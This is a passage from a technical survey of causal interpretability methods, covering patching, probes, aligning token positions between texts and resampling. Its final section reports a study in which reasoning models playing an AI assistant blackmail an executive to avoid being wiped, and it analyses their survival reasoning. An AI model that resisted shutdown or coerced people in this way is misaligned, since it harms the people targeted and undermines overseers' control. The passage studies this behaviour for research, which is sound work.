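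Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, demonstrate this with a tiny transformer that they compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies only the position of each token. Patching this connection from another prompt of equal length changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the connection appears irrelevant. Setting it to zero removes the position and breaks the computation. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task. Three automatic search methods recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of replacement as the search.

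They found similar sensitivity in a well-known circuit for the gift task in GPT-2 small. When its discoverers replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations from sentences containing three unrelated names, the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference. Other reasonable ways of running the test gave results above 100 percent or below 0. The figure also depended on the order of the names in the sentence and varied widely between prompts.

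A well-chosen edit can make two explanations predict different answers. Suppose a multiple-choice question has options A to D, and D is correct. A state near the end of the prompt might hold the correct option's position (fourth) or its letter (D). If the edited question moves the correct option to second place and keeps the letters, patching the state from the edited run into the original gives B under either explanation. If the edit also relabels the options P, Q, R and S, the patch still gives B if the state holds the position, but gives Q if it holds the letter. For this reason, MIB includes pairs that change both the position and the letters.

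MIB's addition problems show a trade-off between keeping edits small and making results informative. To test whether a state holds the carried 1 in 17 + 25, a researcher can patch in the same state from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the patch changes only the carry, the model should answer 32, which is the answer to neither problem. MIB also pairs 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, which keeps the tens digits fixed and reduces the risk of side effects. But removing the carry from 17 + 75 gives 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71, so a patch that copied the whole answer would look the same.

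### A digit that every later state remembers

Instead of patching, many researchers train a probe on the state where the answer begins. If the probe can decode a value there, they conclude that the model has computed it. If the probe fails, they conclude that the model has not. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested both conclusions with minimal pairs and found neither reliable.

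The first experiment used a value that needs no computing, a digit copied from the question. Shalev Merin took school arithmetic problems and made ten copies of each, identical except for the last digit of one number, which gave 137 families of prompts from 77 questions. The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two sizes of Ouro, which runs its layers several times. Since the copies in a family differ by one token, any difference between their states at the end of the prompt must come from that digit. Shalev Merin subtracted each family's average state and trained a probe on what was left.

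On test questions from a larger collection, this probe identified the digit with an accuracy of 0.79 to 0.96, depending on the model, compared with 0.10 for guessing. Ordinary probes, which use one prompt at a time, did much worse on the same questions. After training on about 45,000 questions, the best reached 0.31 in the larger Ouro model and 0.52 in the larger Qwen model. The 0.52 came from Qwen's last layer, and no other Qwen layer tested exceeded 0.29.

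The minimal-pair probe uses all ten versions of a test question, so it can show that the digit is present but can't read it from a single new prompt. With only one other version for comparison, its accuracy was 0.65 to 0.90. The digit is hard to read because changing it barely changes the model's state. In the smaller Ouro model, the states for the ten versions of a question varied only 5 to 7 percent as much as the states for different questions. A probe's failure to find a value is therefore weak evidence that the value is absent.

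A successful probe is also ambiguous. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a park with 43 red benches to each problem and varied either the number or the colour. In the smaller Ouro model, the minimal-pair probe identified the number's last digit with 0.96 to 1.00 accuracy and the colour with 0.99 to 1.00, even though changing the number almost never changed the first token of the answer. Probes could identify every token that Shalev Merin varied. A probe that appears to detect a computed sum may therefore be detecting the numbers being added.

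To separate the two, Shalev Merin asks five questions about a value that a model may have computed:

1. Can a probe read the value better from the state than from the input digits alone?
2. Does the value follow the operation? If "gave her" becomes "took", *a* + *b* should give way to *a* − *b*.
3. Does it follow the operation more closely than it would in artificial states that only mix the inputs together?
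4. Is it easier to read than other combinations of the inputs? This comparison is descriptive and doesn't decide the result.
5. Does the answer change when that part of the state changes?

The last test is a partial patch, which Shalev Merin calls a clamp. It replaces only the part of the state that lies along the directions in which the state moves as the value changes. Because a computed value depends on the input digits, its directions overlap with theirs, so a clamp may also transfer a copied digit. Shalev Merin prevents this by removing the shared directions before making the replacement, a step called projecting out the copy.

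In two-step problems, the model must work out *b* from two digits and then add it to or subtract it from a third number, *k*. Earlier work by Kudo and colleagues concluded that models work out *b* only while writing their reasoning. When Qwen2.5-7B answered directly, replacing *b*'s directions made it give the other problem's answer in 28 to 35 percent of pairs. After Shalev Merin projected out the copied digit and the answer, this fell to 1 to 3 percent.

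So the higher figure doesn't show that the model used an early value of *b*. The lower one doesn't rule it out either, because the projection left only 35 to 54 percent of *b*'s directions, too few for the clamp to be reliable. Shalev Merin therefore built new pairs in which both problems had the same answer but different values of *b* and *k*. A transferred *b* would then produce a number that is the answer to neither problem. The projection now kept 85 percent of *b*'s directions, and the clamp produced the predicted number in 4 percent of pairs, while replacing the copied digit alone produced it in 88 percent.

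A further test replaced the whole state, rather than chosen directions within it, at all five positions between the equation for *b* and the token just before the answer. This produced the predicted number in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of pairs, so the model doesn't appear to carry *b* alone forward. When the two problems had the same *k* but different answers, this replacement produced the other problem's answer in about 8 percent of pairs. The model may carry the answer, or *b* together with *k*, weakly before it writes anything.

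A clamp that never worked would give low numbers everywhere, so Shalev Merin also tested it where the model certainly uses the value. Qwen2.5-7B completed "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which requires identifying the country without writing it. Replacing the country's directions at the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79 percent of 1,038 pairs. The same replacement at the last token of the prompt never changed the answer, although a simple readout identified the country there with at least 0.92 accuracy from layer 12. Replacing the whole state there had no effect either, so the model did not use the country information at that position.

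The operation test needed more repair because its first version, which compared probe accuracy, failed on a value that the model was about to write. Random functions of the two digits were as easy to read as the sum. A revised version measures how much of the variation in the state each value explains, and it passed two new checks. In the smaller Ouro model, the revised test showed signs of an unwritten sum that followed the operation, but the sum explained less than 1 percent of the remaining variation. Clamping the sum changed the answer in about 4 percent of pairs, compared with 0.3 percent for random directions, so it is still unclear whether the model uses the sum. In small models trained from scratch, the revised test also responded to values that were present but unused, so it can't replace the clamp.

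### Edits that change too much

Even a one-word edit can change several features. In the gift sentence, changing the second "John" to "Mary" also changes who gives the book and moves the recipient's name from second place to first. In the answer about Rome, changing "caused" to "may have caused" adds doubt but also lengthens the sentence. Replacing "certainly" with "possibly" would keep the length the same if the model treats each word as one token, but it would still change the wording.

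A researcher can deal with this by making several edits for the same feature, each with different side effects. If "possibly", "some historians argue" and a question mark all produce the same patching result, the result probably doesn't depend on the wording of any one edit. This doesn't work if the edits share a side effect. If every doubtful version is longer than its confident counterpart, doubt and length are still confounded, however many versions there are. Zhang and Nanda also recommend editing different tokens where the task allows it, because each edit can reveal parts of the mechanism that the others don't.

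### What one template leaves out

The effect of patching one component on one pair of texts is exact, because repeating the run gives the same result. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that this effect varies greatly between pairs, even among sentences of the same type. They also found that resampling the data, paraphrasing the prompts or altering the second text differently changed the circuits built from these effects.

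Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute the effect of paraphrasing to templates. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small matches a verb to a singular or plural noun. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one circuit for a whole task may be infeasible, since people can phrase the task in endless ways.

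That conclusion assumes that different connections mean different computations. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task in which the model repeats a token from earlier in the sequence. They kept the task the same and varied how common the tokens were in the models' training data. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The tests can detect a real difference, since they did so in small models that had learned two separate rules.

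Makou and colleagues changed the tokens and Wu and colleagues changed the templates, so the two results don't contradict each other. But low overlap alone doesn't show that GPT-2 small matches verbs in two different ways. A better test would be to run the circuit found with one template on prompts from the other.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) have stronger evidence that templates matter, because they also examined what information the attention heads receive. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, they traced a circuit for each gift sentence without using an edited counterpart. The circuits grouped by the order of the names in GPT-2 small and by smaller differences in wording in Pythia-160M. Heads in different groups received systematically different information about which name to choose.

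An experiment with one template therefore gives a local effect. Using many templates helps if the researcher also reports the result for each one. If a patch has a recovery of 1 in half the templates and 0 in the rest, the average of 0.5 describes none of them. Méloux and colleagues recommend rerunning the analysis on many random resamples of the data and reporting how much the circuit changes. One entry in the shared task that Arad and colleagues describe used resampling to discard connections whose effect changed sign, and it was among the best at matching the full model's behaviour. Resampling can't show what would happen with a template missing from the data, so researchers should hold some templates back for a final test.

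### Text the model would not write

An edit can also produce off-policy text, meaning text the model would be very unlikely to write. This matters more in the model's own answer than in a prompt, because prompts come from users and vary widely. If a researcher inserts "possibly" where the model would almost never write it, the patch may show how the model handles an odd sentence instead of how it expresses doubt. Off-policy edits to a model's written reasoning also tend to have weak effects.

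A researcher can check an edit by running the model on the edited text and looking at the probability of each token. If the model gave the edited word, say "possibly", a probability of 20 percent, it would often have written that word itself. If the probability was one in a million, sampling would almost never produce the edited answer. The rest of the answer needs the same check, because "possibly" may be likely where it stands but make a later sentence such as "There is no doubt about this" very unlikely. Ordinary samples also contain some unlikely tokens, so a fair check compares the edited answer's probabilities with those in unedited answers.

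An edit can pass this check and still change more than the intended feature. The check may also leave few usable edits. For some behaviours, researchers have found no edits that work, for example when trying to build minimal pairs for AI agents that browse the web.

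## Patching directly between outputs that differ in length, wording and content

In a minimal pair, the tenth token of one text corresponds to the tenth token of the other, so a researcher knows where each copied state belongs. The tokens in the two answers about Rome don't line up this way, so the researcher must first decide which source position supplies the state for each target position. Any rule for matching positions assumes something about the texts, and where that assumption fails, the rule itself introduces another difference between the runs.

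### Matching positions

The simplest rule pairs tokens by position and ignores the extra tokens in the longer text. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses this rule in a software library for studying reward models, which score answers to guide the training of other language models. One run contains a question and an answer that people preferred, and the other contains the same question and an answer they rejected. The library copies the output of one attention or MLP layer from one run to the other at every position up to the length of the shorter text. Copying changes nothing in the shared question, so the patch takes effect only in the answers.

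Nadaf considers this the right rule for such pairs, but it assumes that the thirtieth token of a good answer has the same function as the thirtieth token of a bad one. The rule also affects the two directions of patching differently, because the reward model computes its score from the last token. If the target is the shorter text, its last token receives a state from the middle of the longer one, but if the target is the longer text, its last token keeps its own output from the patched layer.

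One of Nadaf's results suggests that the rule can do damage. For a single pair of answers, patching the first layer's MLP changed the score by 30.3 points, while the average gap between preferred and rejected answers in that group was 6.4. Unless this pair's gap was unusually wide, the patch changed the score by several times the difference between the two answers. Nadaf argues that the effect is large because nothing later in the model can make up for the early layers. But the first MLP also works on information still close to the individual words, so matching by number gives each word part of the processing of an unrelated word. Scrambling the answer in this way would also produce a large effect.

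A second rule uses landmarks. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied how a small model chooses between a modest reward soon and a large one later. They wrote their prompts from a template with labelled sections, such as SITUATION, CONSTRAINT and ACTION. The prompts still varied in length, because different amounts and deadlines take different numbers of tokens. The researchers therefore matched the labels first and spread the positions between them proportionally:

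p′ = a′ + (p − a) / (b − a) × (b′ − a′)

Here p is a position between landmarks a and b in one prompt, and p′ is the matching position between the corresponding landmarks a′ and b′ in the other. If a section runs from token 40 to 60 in one prompt and from token 38 to 48 in the other, the formula matches token 50 with token 43.

This alignment assumes that both texts have the same sections in the same order, and that each section progresses at a steady pace. It cannot match content that appears in only one text. In one of the paper's pairs, the first prompt includes a 24-token constraint with a deadline of 8 months, and the model chooses $20,000 in 6 months. The second prompt has no deadline, and the model chooses $500,000 in 10 years. The 24 tokens have no counterpart, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues align only the remaining sections. The plague and the coinage in the doubtful answer about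 Rome have no counterpart either. Free-form answers also have no section labels.

Padding adds filler tokens to the shorter text until it is as long as the other. Filler at the end aligns the texts from their first tokens, and filler at the front aligns them from their last. Either way, the longer text's extra content lines up only with filler. A state copied into filler has no effect if the model ignores the filler, and a state copied out of filler carries none of the source text's content. Researchers can avoid the problem when they control the content. For addition, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* patches only between problems whose numbers have the same digit counts. The paper's clean-to-clean variant uses the model's own responses, and fixing their length in advance would change how the model writes.

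The last option is to patch a single position, usually the final one before the answer. That position can attend to everything before it, so the researcher doesn't have to match the rest of the text. This method assumes that the final state captures the relevant difference and that the final positions play the same role in both runs. The second assumption is more plausible in *From Semantics to Readout* (2026), which studies a model that reports when a sound occurs in a recording. Its paired runs use the same recording but ask about different sounds. Both end with "The event occurs from", so the last token is the same and a start time should come next.

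The same paper also patches the average state over the phrase that names the sound. Averaging works for phrases of any length, but it loses the differences between the words' states. The results suggest that the last token's state in late layers most directly controls the first timestamp the model writes, while the rest of the interval also depends on later computation. A single final state may therefore have limited control over two paragraphs about Rome.

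The rule for matching token positions between two answers can determine what information a patch transfers. Suppose the confident answer has 60 tokens, with "476" at token 45, and the doubtful answer has 180 tokens. A researcher wants to replace the state at "476" with a state from the doubtful answer.

| Rule | State that replaces the one at "476" |
|---|---|
| Match by number | Token 45, "plague" |
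| Interpolate between the start and the end | Token 135, "coinage" |
| Pad the front of the confident answer | Token 165, "historians" |

When a researcher patches activations from a doubtful answer into a confident one, the matching rule may pair a date in the confident answer with words that aren't dates. If the model then continues in a doubtful tone, the patch may have carried over doubt or a rival cause, or it may have removed information about the year. The matching rule created that last possibility, because a doubtful answer can give a date as easily as a confident one. A researcher can test how much the rule matters by shifting the match a few tokens or repeating the patch under another rule. If the effect appears under only one alignment, it probably depends on the particular words that alignment pairs.

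### Copying written reasoning into a direct answer

In their arithmetic experiment, Mehrafarin and colleagues avoided matching whole texts by copying states from the written reasoning, one at a time, into the last position of the direct-answer prompt. They chose that position because, in a trial on 64 questions, patches there moved the model furthest from its original answer. The main experiment covered all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems. They counted a patch as successful if the last number in the model's output was the right answer.

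Qwen 2.5 7B behaved much like LLaMA 3.1 8B. It solved 19.8 percent of the questions directly and 89.2 percent with reasoning, and at least one patch succeeded for 99.7 percent. The large number of patches tried inflates the last figure for both models. In a sample of 100 questions, LLaMA had about 65,000 successful patches, or about 650 per question.

Using one location for every question gives a more informative figure. When LLaMA had enough room to write, patching at the best single combination of layer and relative position solved 80 percent of the questions. This location was in the first quarter of the reasoning, and no location in the other three quarters exceeded 24 percent. The researchers picked it after seeing the results, but using one location gives far fewer chances to succeed by luck than trying thousands.

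The 80 percent is close to the 84.6 percent that LLaMA solves when it reasons openly, as we would expect if the patch mainly made it start reasoning. LLaMA's success after a patch also depended heavily on what it wrote.

| What LLaMA wrote after the patch | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| Abbreviated reasoning | 36.6% |
| Only a final answer | 10.8% |

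When the patched model gave only a final answer, it did little better than the 8.7 percent it gets with no patch. If the copied states had usually contained the solution, the model should often have been able to state it without writing any steps.

Mehrafarin and colleagues have some evidence that the content of the state matters too. Full reasoning led to the right answer more often when it was triggered by a state from a verb than by one from a number, so the form of the output can't explain everything. However, a state from a number may start the model in the middle of a calculation, which could cause mistakes whatever else the state contained.

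The published examples also show how a patch can transfer wording from the source output to the target output. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45 percent more pears, and the model must give the total number of fruits. The source run wrongly answered 229. After a patch from the word "find", the target run began "find the number of pears George has", redid the calculation and reached the right answer, 490. In five of the ten examples, the patched output starts with the same word as the patched token.

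All ten examples come from source runs that ended in a wrong answer. LLaMA's reasoning failed on 211 questions, and for all but six of them, at least one patch succeeded. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that faulty reasoning can still contain the information needed to solve the problem. But a patch that makes the model reason again also gives it another attempt, and with so many patches per question, some attempts would probably succeed.

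The random vectors that the researchers used as a control were the extreme case of a wider test, which they call a direction-noise control. They took the 65,000 successful patches and turned each copied state h away from its original direction without changing its length:

h̃ = ‖h‖ (α ĥ + √(1 − α²) û)

Here ĥ is the original direction, û is a random direction at right angles to it, and α is the similarity between the new state and the old one.

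| Similarity to the original state (α) | Patches that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | 33.3% |
| 0 | 20.7% |

The direction clearly matters, but the control covers only patches that had already worked. Mehrafarin and colleagues left out the failed patches because noise might turn some of them into successes by chance and inflate the result. A baseline has to count those chance successes. Most of LLaMA's original patches failed, and the control doesn't show how often random vectors would have succeeded across the full set.

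At a similarity of 0.5, two-thirds of the patches still worked, even though only a quarter of the vector's squared length lies in the original direction. That much noise might disrupt a coarse signal to start explaining less than it would disrupt exact quantities, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The runs differ in their instructions as well as their reasoning. The source state also comes from the middle of a reply, while the target position is just before the reply begins. These differences accompany the reasoning in every pair, so their effects can't be separated from the effect of the reasoning. A patch from reasoning about a different question would transfer the step-by-step style without this question's solution, but Mehrafarin and colleagues did not try one.

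### A web agent that invents page elements

The arithmetic runs at least shared a question, but comparable runs are much harder to find when a model browses live websites. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct act as an agent on such sites, carrying out each task through a series of actions. At each step, the model received the task, a summary of the page, its recent steps and a list of available actions from which it had to choose. The researchers counted any action not on the list as invented. For example, when the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, the model tried to type into a search box that did not exist, although it could have clicked "Shop". Over 300 episodes, it took 2,071 actions and invented 32.6 percent of them.

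Aghzal and colleagues decided against patching directly between steps where the model chose a valid action and steps where it invented one, because the steps came from different pages, tasks and histories. They tried to build closer pairs by deleting the model's chosen action from the list of available actions and running the step again. Only 38 percent of these deletions led the model to invent an action.

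The runs also diverged quickly. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action in 28 percent of pairs, and the pages they had reached shared only 52 percent of their combined vocabulary. The runs chose the same action in 22 percent of pairs after two steps and 27 percent after three. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that swapping states between the runs at these later steps would not be meaningful. Live websites can change on their own, so repeating some runs without any deletion would show how much of the divergence the deletion caused.

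At the first step, the prompts still differ by only one list entry, so a researcher could patch there. But deleting that entry also changes what counts as an error. If a state patched in from the original run makes the model name the deleted action, the researcher would have to record an invented action because the shortened list no longer contains it, even though the patch carried over a choice that was valid in the original run.

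Aghzal and colleagues used patching in another way, on steps where the model had invented an element called "Search". They added random noise to one part of the prompt, then restored the original states one at a time. Both runs used the same prompt, so every position in one run had an exact match in the other.

| Part of the prompt with noise | Probability of "Search" under noise | Largest recovery from one restored state |
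|---|---|---|
| Start of the field that identifies the element | 0.682 | 0.013 |
| Task description | 0.672 | 0.012 |
| List of actions | 0.325 | 0.360 |

The list evidently influenced the choice, but the experiment doesn't show which of the list's properties mattered. The model may have written "Search" because the list was long, because some entries resembled a search box, or because nothing on it suited the task. Noise destroys all these properties at once, and restoring the states brings them all back.

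The largest recovery came at the last of the model's 28 layers, so its location is limited evidence of what led the model to predict "Search". If the restored state was at the position where the model picks its next word, it already contained the finished prediction, and restoring it would bring back "Search" regardless of how the model had arrived at it. The figures fit this reading, because 0.325 plus 0.360 is 0.685, about the same as the probability when the noise fell elsewhere. Restoring only the output of an attention layer or an MLP recovered at most 0.075.

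The part of the prompt that needed noise also varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element and could recover it from its history when noise hid the list.

Other methods gave clearer results. Given one invented action and one valid one, a probe on the model's state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, ranked them correctly about 80 percent of the time. The researchers also trained a probe at the point where the model starts to identify the element, and added a vector along that probe's direction to the model's state. This corrected 85 percent of invented actions and spoiled 7 percent of valid ones. When they changed only the layout of the action list, the same vector corrected 58 percent of invented actions. The direction therefore depended partly on the layout, which has nothing to do with whether an element exists.

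### When a copied state does not fit its new context

Some interventions on the web agent produced invented actions that looked nothing like its usual mistakes. The agent normally invents something plausible, such as "Search make, model, or keyword". When Aghzal and colleagues multiplied one MLP's output by ten, the model turned a valid element name into a string that began "VA R-1000000000". Both count as invented, but the garbled string is a sign that the intervention broke the model.

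Multiplying an output by ten can cause damage because it creates an extreme state. Patching can also cause damage, because a state copied from an ordinary run can still be abnormal in the target. Suppose a researcher copies the state at "coinage" into the position of "476", halfway up the model's layers. In the doubtful answer, later tokens could attend to "coinage" and the sentence around it, but the confident answer doesn't contain that sentence. The patch also changes only the upper layers at that position. When later tokens attend to it, attention heads in the lower layers still receive information from "476", while those in the upper layers receive information from "coinage". No ordinary text produces this combination.

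Grant and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. As Nadaf summarises their work, patching can push a model's states outside their normal range, and some large effects then come from circuits that ordinary text never activates. Nadaf's library includes a check based on this idea. It collects states from unpatched runs, computes their average μ and their covariance Σ (how the entries vary together), and measures how far a patched state a lies from the average:

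D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

D is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary states vary little. The library flags a state if D exceeds 2. It labels the deviation harmless if the patch changes the score by less than a tenth of the gap between the two answers, and pernicious if the change is larger.

Checking how far patched states lie from the average is sound, but a threshold of 2 is too low for vectors with thousands of entries. States in the reward models Nadaf tested have 4,096 entries. If they varied along a bell curve in every direction, a typical unpatched state would lie about √4,096, or 64, from the average. A researcher should therefore measure the distance for unpatched states that were not used to estimate μ and Σ, and flag only patched states that lie beyond nearly all of them. The size of a patch's effect is also a poor guide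 to harm, because a patch that transfers the intended feature should have a large effect too.

For natural pairs, the result of a distance check depends on where the researcher measures. The copied state comes from an ordinary run, so it will usually pass the check at the point where it is patched in. Any misfit should appear in later layers and at later tokens, once the model has combined the copied state with the rest of the target text.

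The output offers evidence that is easier to obtain. In the pair with the 8-month deadline, Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured how widely the model spread its probability across tokens when choosing. Before the patch, it was almost certain. After a patch around layer 22, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The researchers interpret this as genuine uncertainty while the model shifts from one answer to the other. But the prompt offered only two options, and uncertainty between two options can't exceed that of two equally likely tokens. Some of the probability must have gone to tokens that were not valid answers, which suggests that the patch also disrupted the model.

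Reading the patched text also helps. In the arithmetic experiment, 17 to 21 percent of LLaMA's outputs, depending on which quarter of the reasoning the patch came from, were empty, close to gibberish or lacked a usable number. If only right answers are counted, all of these outputs become evidence that the copied state lacked useful information, when the patch may have broken the run. In the Rome example, the error could go the other way. A disrupted model spreads its probability over many words, including "perhaps" and "possibly", so damage could raise a score based on hedging words and be misread as doubt.

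### Using a successful patch to choose the next test

If a patch from the doubtful answer makes the confident one doubtful, while the text stays coherent and the later states look normal, the researcher can conclude that some difference between the two answers at the patched position and layer is enough to make this target answer doubtful. If the patch works only in a few middle layers at the end of the first sentence, the researcher can focus on those sites in experiments that would be too slow or expensive to run across the whole model.

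A failed patch is less informative. The patched site may not encode doubt, the matching rule may have paired the wrong tokens, or an unpatched pathway may have kept the target's output confident.

Which source positions work can also suggest what the patch carries. If a state from the opening sentence works as well as one from the paragraph about the plague, the doubt probably doesn't depend on the model having already written about the plague, although it may have been about to. If the patched answer hedges but still names only the Gothic invasions, the model can express the doubt without listing rival causes, and the researcher can then look for a confident and a doubtful answer that name the same cause.

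## Comparing continuations sampled from the same point

Researchers can get two answers that agree on most of the facts by stopping the model partway through an answer and sampling several continuations from there. Suppose the answer about Rome begins "The Western Empire fell in 476." One continuation goes on with "Gothic armies had" and another with "Historians still debate". These runs form a shared-prefix pair. Their text and internal states are identical until the first token that differs, because a state depends only on the tokens up to its position. Patching a state from before that token from one run into the other therefore changes nothing.

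### What the random draw settles

*Heads or Tails* (2025) treats a language model as a causal system in which each new token depends on the text so far and on a random number between 0 and 1. If "Gothic" has a probability of 0.6 and "Historians" 0.3, the software might pick "Gothic" when the number is below 0.6 and "Historians" when it is between 0.6 and 0.9. Because the number is independent of the text so far, the choice of token is a randomized experiment. The researcher also knows the probabilities, provided they account for temperature and any other sampling settings.

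This means that the researcher doesn't have to wait for a particular draw. Answers that happened to continue with "Historians" have the same distribution as answers in which the researcher typed the word. The effect of the token in this text is a simple difference:

effect = average outcome after "Historians" − average outcome after "Gothic"

The formula works within one prefix. Pooling different prefixes reintroduces confounding, because the model writes "Historians" more often after some openings than others, and those openings may lead to doubtful answers whichever token is chosen. Comparing the tokens within each prefix and then averaging across prefixes avoids the problem.

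Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, used this design to look for single tokens that change the outcome. They went through a GPT-3.5 response token by token. At each position, they sampled 30 continuations from each of up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5 percent, then weighted the results by the tokens' known probabilities. In one response, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the response named Mia Sara. From then on, the model almost always answered Mia Sara. In an arithmetic problem, the likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or "by".

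A parenthesis can have a causal effect without meaning anything relevant, because it changes which words are likely to come next. Doubt has a clear meaning, but the problem is that it is usually spread over a whole sentence, where the probability of each word depends on the words before it.

Suppose a researcher samples 100 continuations of the opening about Rome, and the next sentence expresses doubt in 40 of them. Of those 40 sentences, 30 also name a second cause of the fall, compared with 6 of the 60 confident ones. Suppose also that doubt raises the chance of an inconclusive ending by 10 percentage points, and that naming a second cause raises it by 40. The doubtful continuations will end inconclusively more often by

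10 + 40 × (0.75 − 0.10) = 36 points

Only 10 of those points come from the doubt. The shared prefix rules out differences that arose before the branch, but not differences within the sentence.

An experimenter can also supply the randomness. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that handle tasks such as customer orders. Whenever an agent proposed an action of a chosen type, a coin flip determined whether a reviewer checked it first. The experimenters defined this treatment in advance, so its meaning didn't depend on what the model wrote. A coin flip could also determine whether to insert a doubtful sentence about Rome, but any effect could still come from the sentence's length or wording rather than its doubt.

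Sawarni and colleagues also distinguish between the effect of one review when later reviews remain random and its effect when no more reviews follow. Researchers who remove a sentence from a model's output face a similar choice, because the model can restate the idea a few lines later.

### Removing a sentence from written reasoning

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to models that write out their reasoning before they act. In its main scenario, a model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm. Alex reads in the company's email that Kyle, the chief technology officer, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 pm. In some runs, Alex blackmails him. The written reasoning often contains sentences about survival, and Macar and colleagues asked whether these sentences contribute to the blackmail.

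They used four reasoning models and collected 20 reasoning traces that led to blackmail from each. For every sentence S, they kept the text before it and sampled 100 continuations. Another language model sorted the resulting actions into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The importance of S is

importance(S) = D_KL[p(action | a dissimilar sentence replaces S) ‖ p(action | S stays)]

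D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is 0 when they match. If there were only two possible actions, a fall in the blackmail rate from 60 to 57 percent would give a divergence of about 0.002, and a fall from 60 to 30 percent would give about 0.18. The divergence doesn't show whether blackmail became more or less common.

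The formula counts only replacements whose meaning differs enough from that of S, as measured by a model that turns sentences into vectors. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which introduced the measure, explains that a replacement with nearly the same meaning reveals little about whether the original mattered. But a dissimilar replacement can differ in every other respect too. The formula therefore measures the effect of the whole sentence compared with the model's usual alternatives.

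By this measure, all types of sentence had similar importance. Macar and colleagues suspected that the models were restoring the deleted ideas, so they devised a stricter version that counts only continuations in which nothing similar to S reappears. When a similar sentence did reappear, they resampled from that point, and repeated this until none did. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds this took.

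Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other type of sentence. Their importance under the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan scored higher. Macar and colleagues conclude that the survival statements are probably rationalizations and that the decision comes from noticing the leverage over Kyle and forming a plan.

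The result for plans follows partly from how the stricter measure is defined. Suppose S is a plan to threaten Kyle with exposure. A continuation with no similar sentence will rarely end in blackmail, because the model would normally write the plan before carrying it out. The measure uses only continuations in which no similar sentence appears, so it selects them by what happens after the intervention, and some of them may have avoided blackmail for unrelated reasons.

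The low score for survival statements is harder to explain this way, and inserting such statements also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. But the prompt includes the shutdown threat in every run, so deleting a sentence about survival doesn't remove it. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and say it doesn't settle whether self-preservation influences the models internally.

### Handwritten sentences and resampled ones

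Many earlier studies edited a model's reasoning by hand. Macar and colleagues argue that such edits understate the text's effect, because the model would not have written the edited text at that point. They tested this with short sentences that might discourage blackmail by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern, suggesting an alternative, considering consequences, calling for a pause or questioning the approach.

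The inserted sentences came from four sources. Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models' reasoning, and sentences from the same model's reasoning in other runs were all off-policy, the last because the model wrote them in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences at the insertion point and kept those whose vectors were close to the intended meaning. They inserted sentences at the five most important positions in each trace, and random positions gave a similar pattern.

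The researchers then compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it. They recorded whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it without changing course, or changed its plan. They also ran the test on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Acknowledged | Plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Acknowledged | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
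| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Other models | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 25.9% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other runs | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 28.9% | 48.6% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the other kinds, mostly because they more often acknowledged them without changing the plan. Resampled sentences changed the plan only 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the others. There is no figure for how often the models change plans when nothing is inserted, which they sometimes do. In a related scenario about whistleblowing, the difference in plan changes was larger. The models changed plans after 87.4 percent of resampled sentences and 70.5 to 78.5 percent of the others. In mathematics, the models ignored resampled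 sentences most often, and handwritten ones changed the plan most often.

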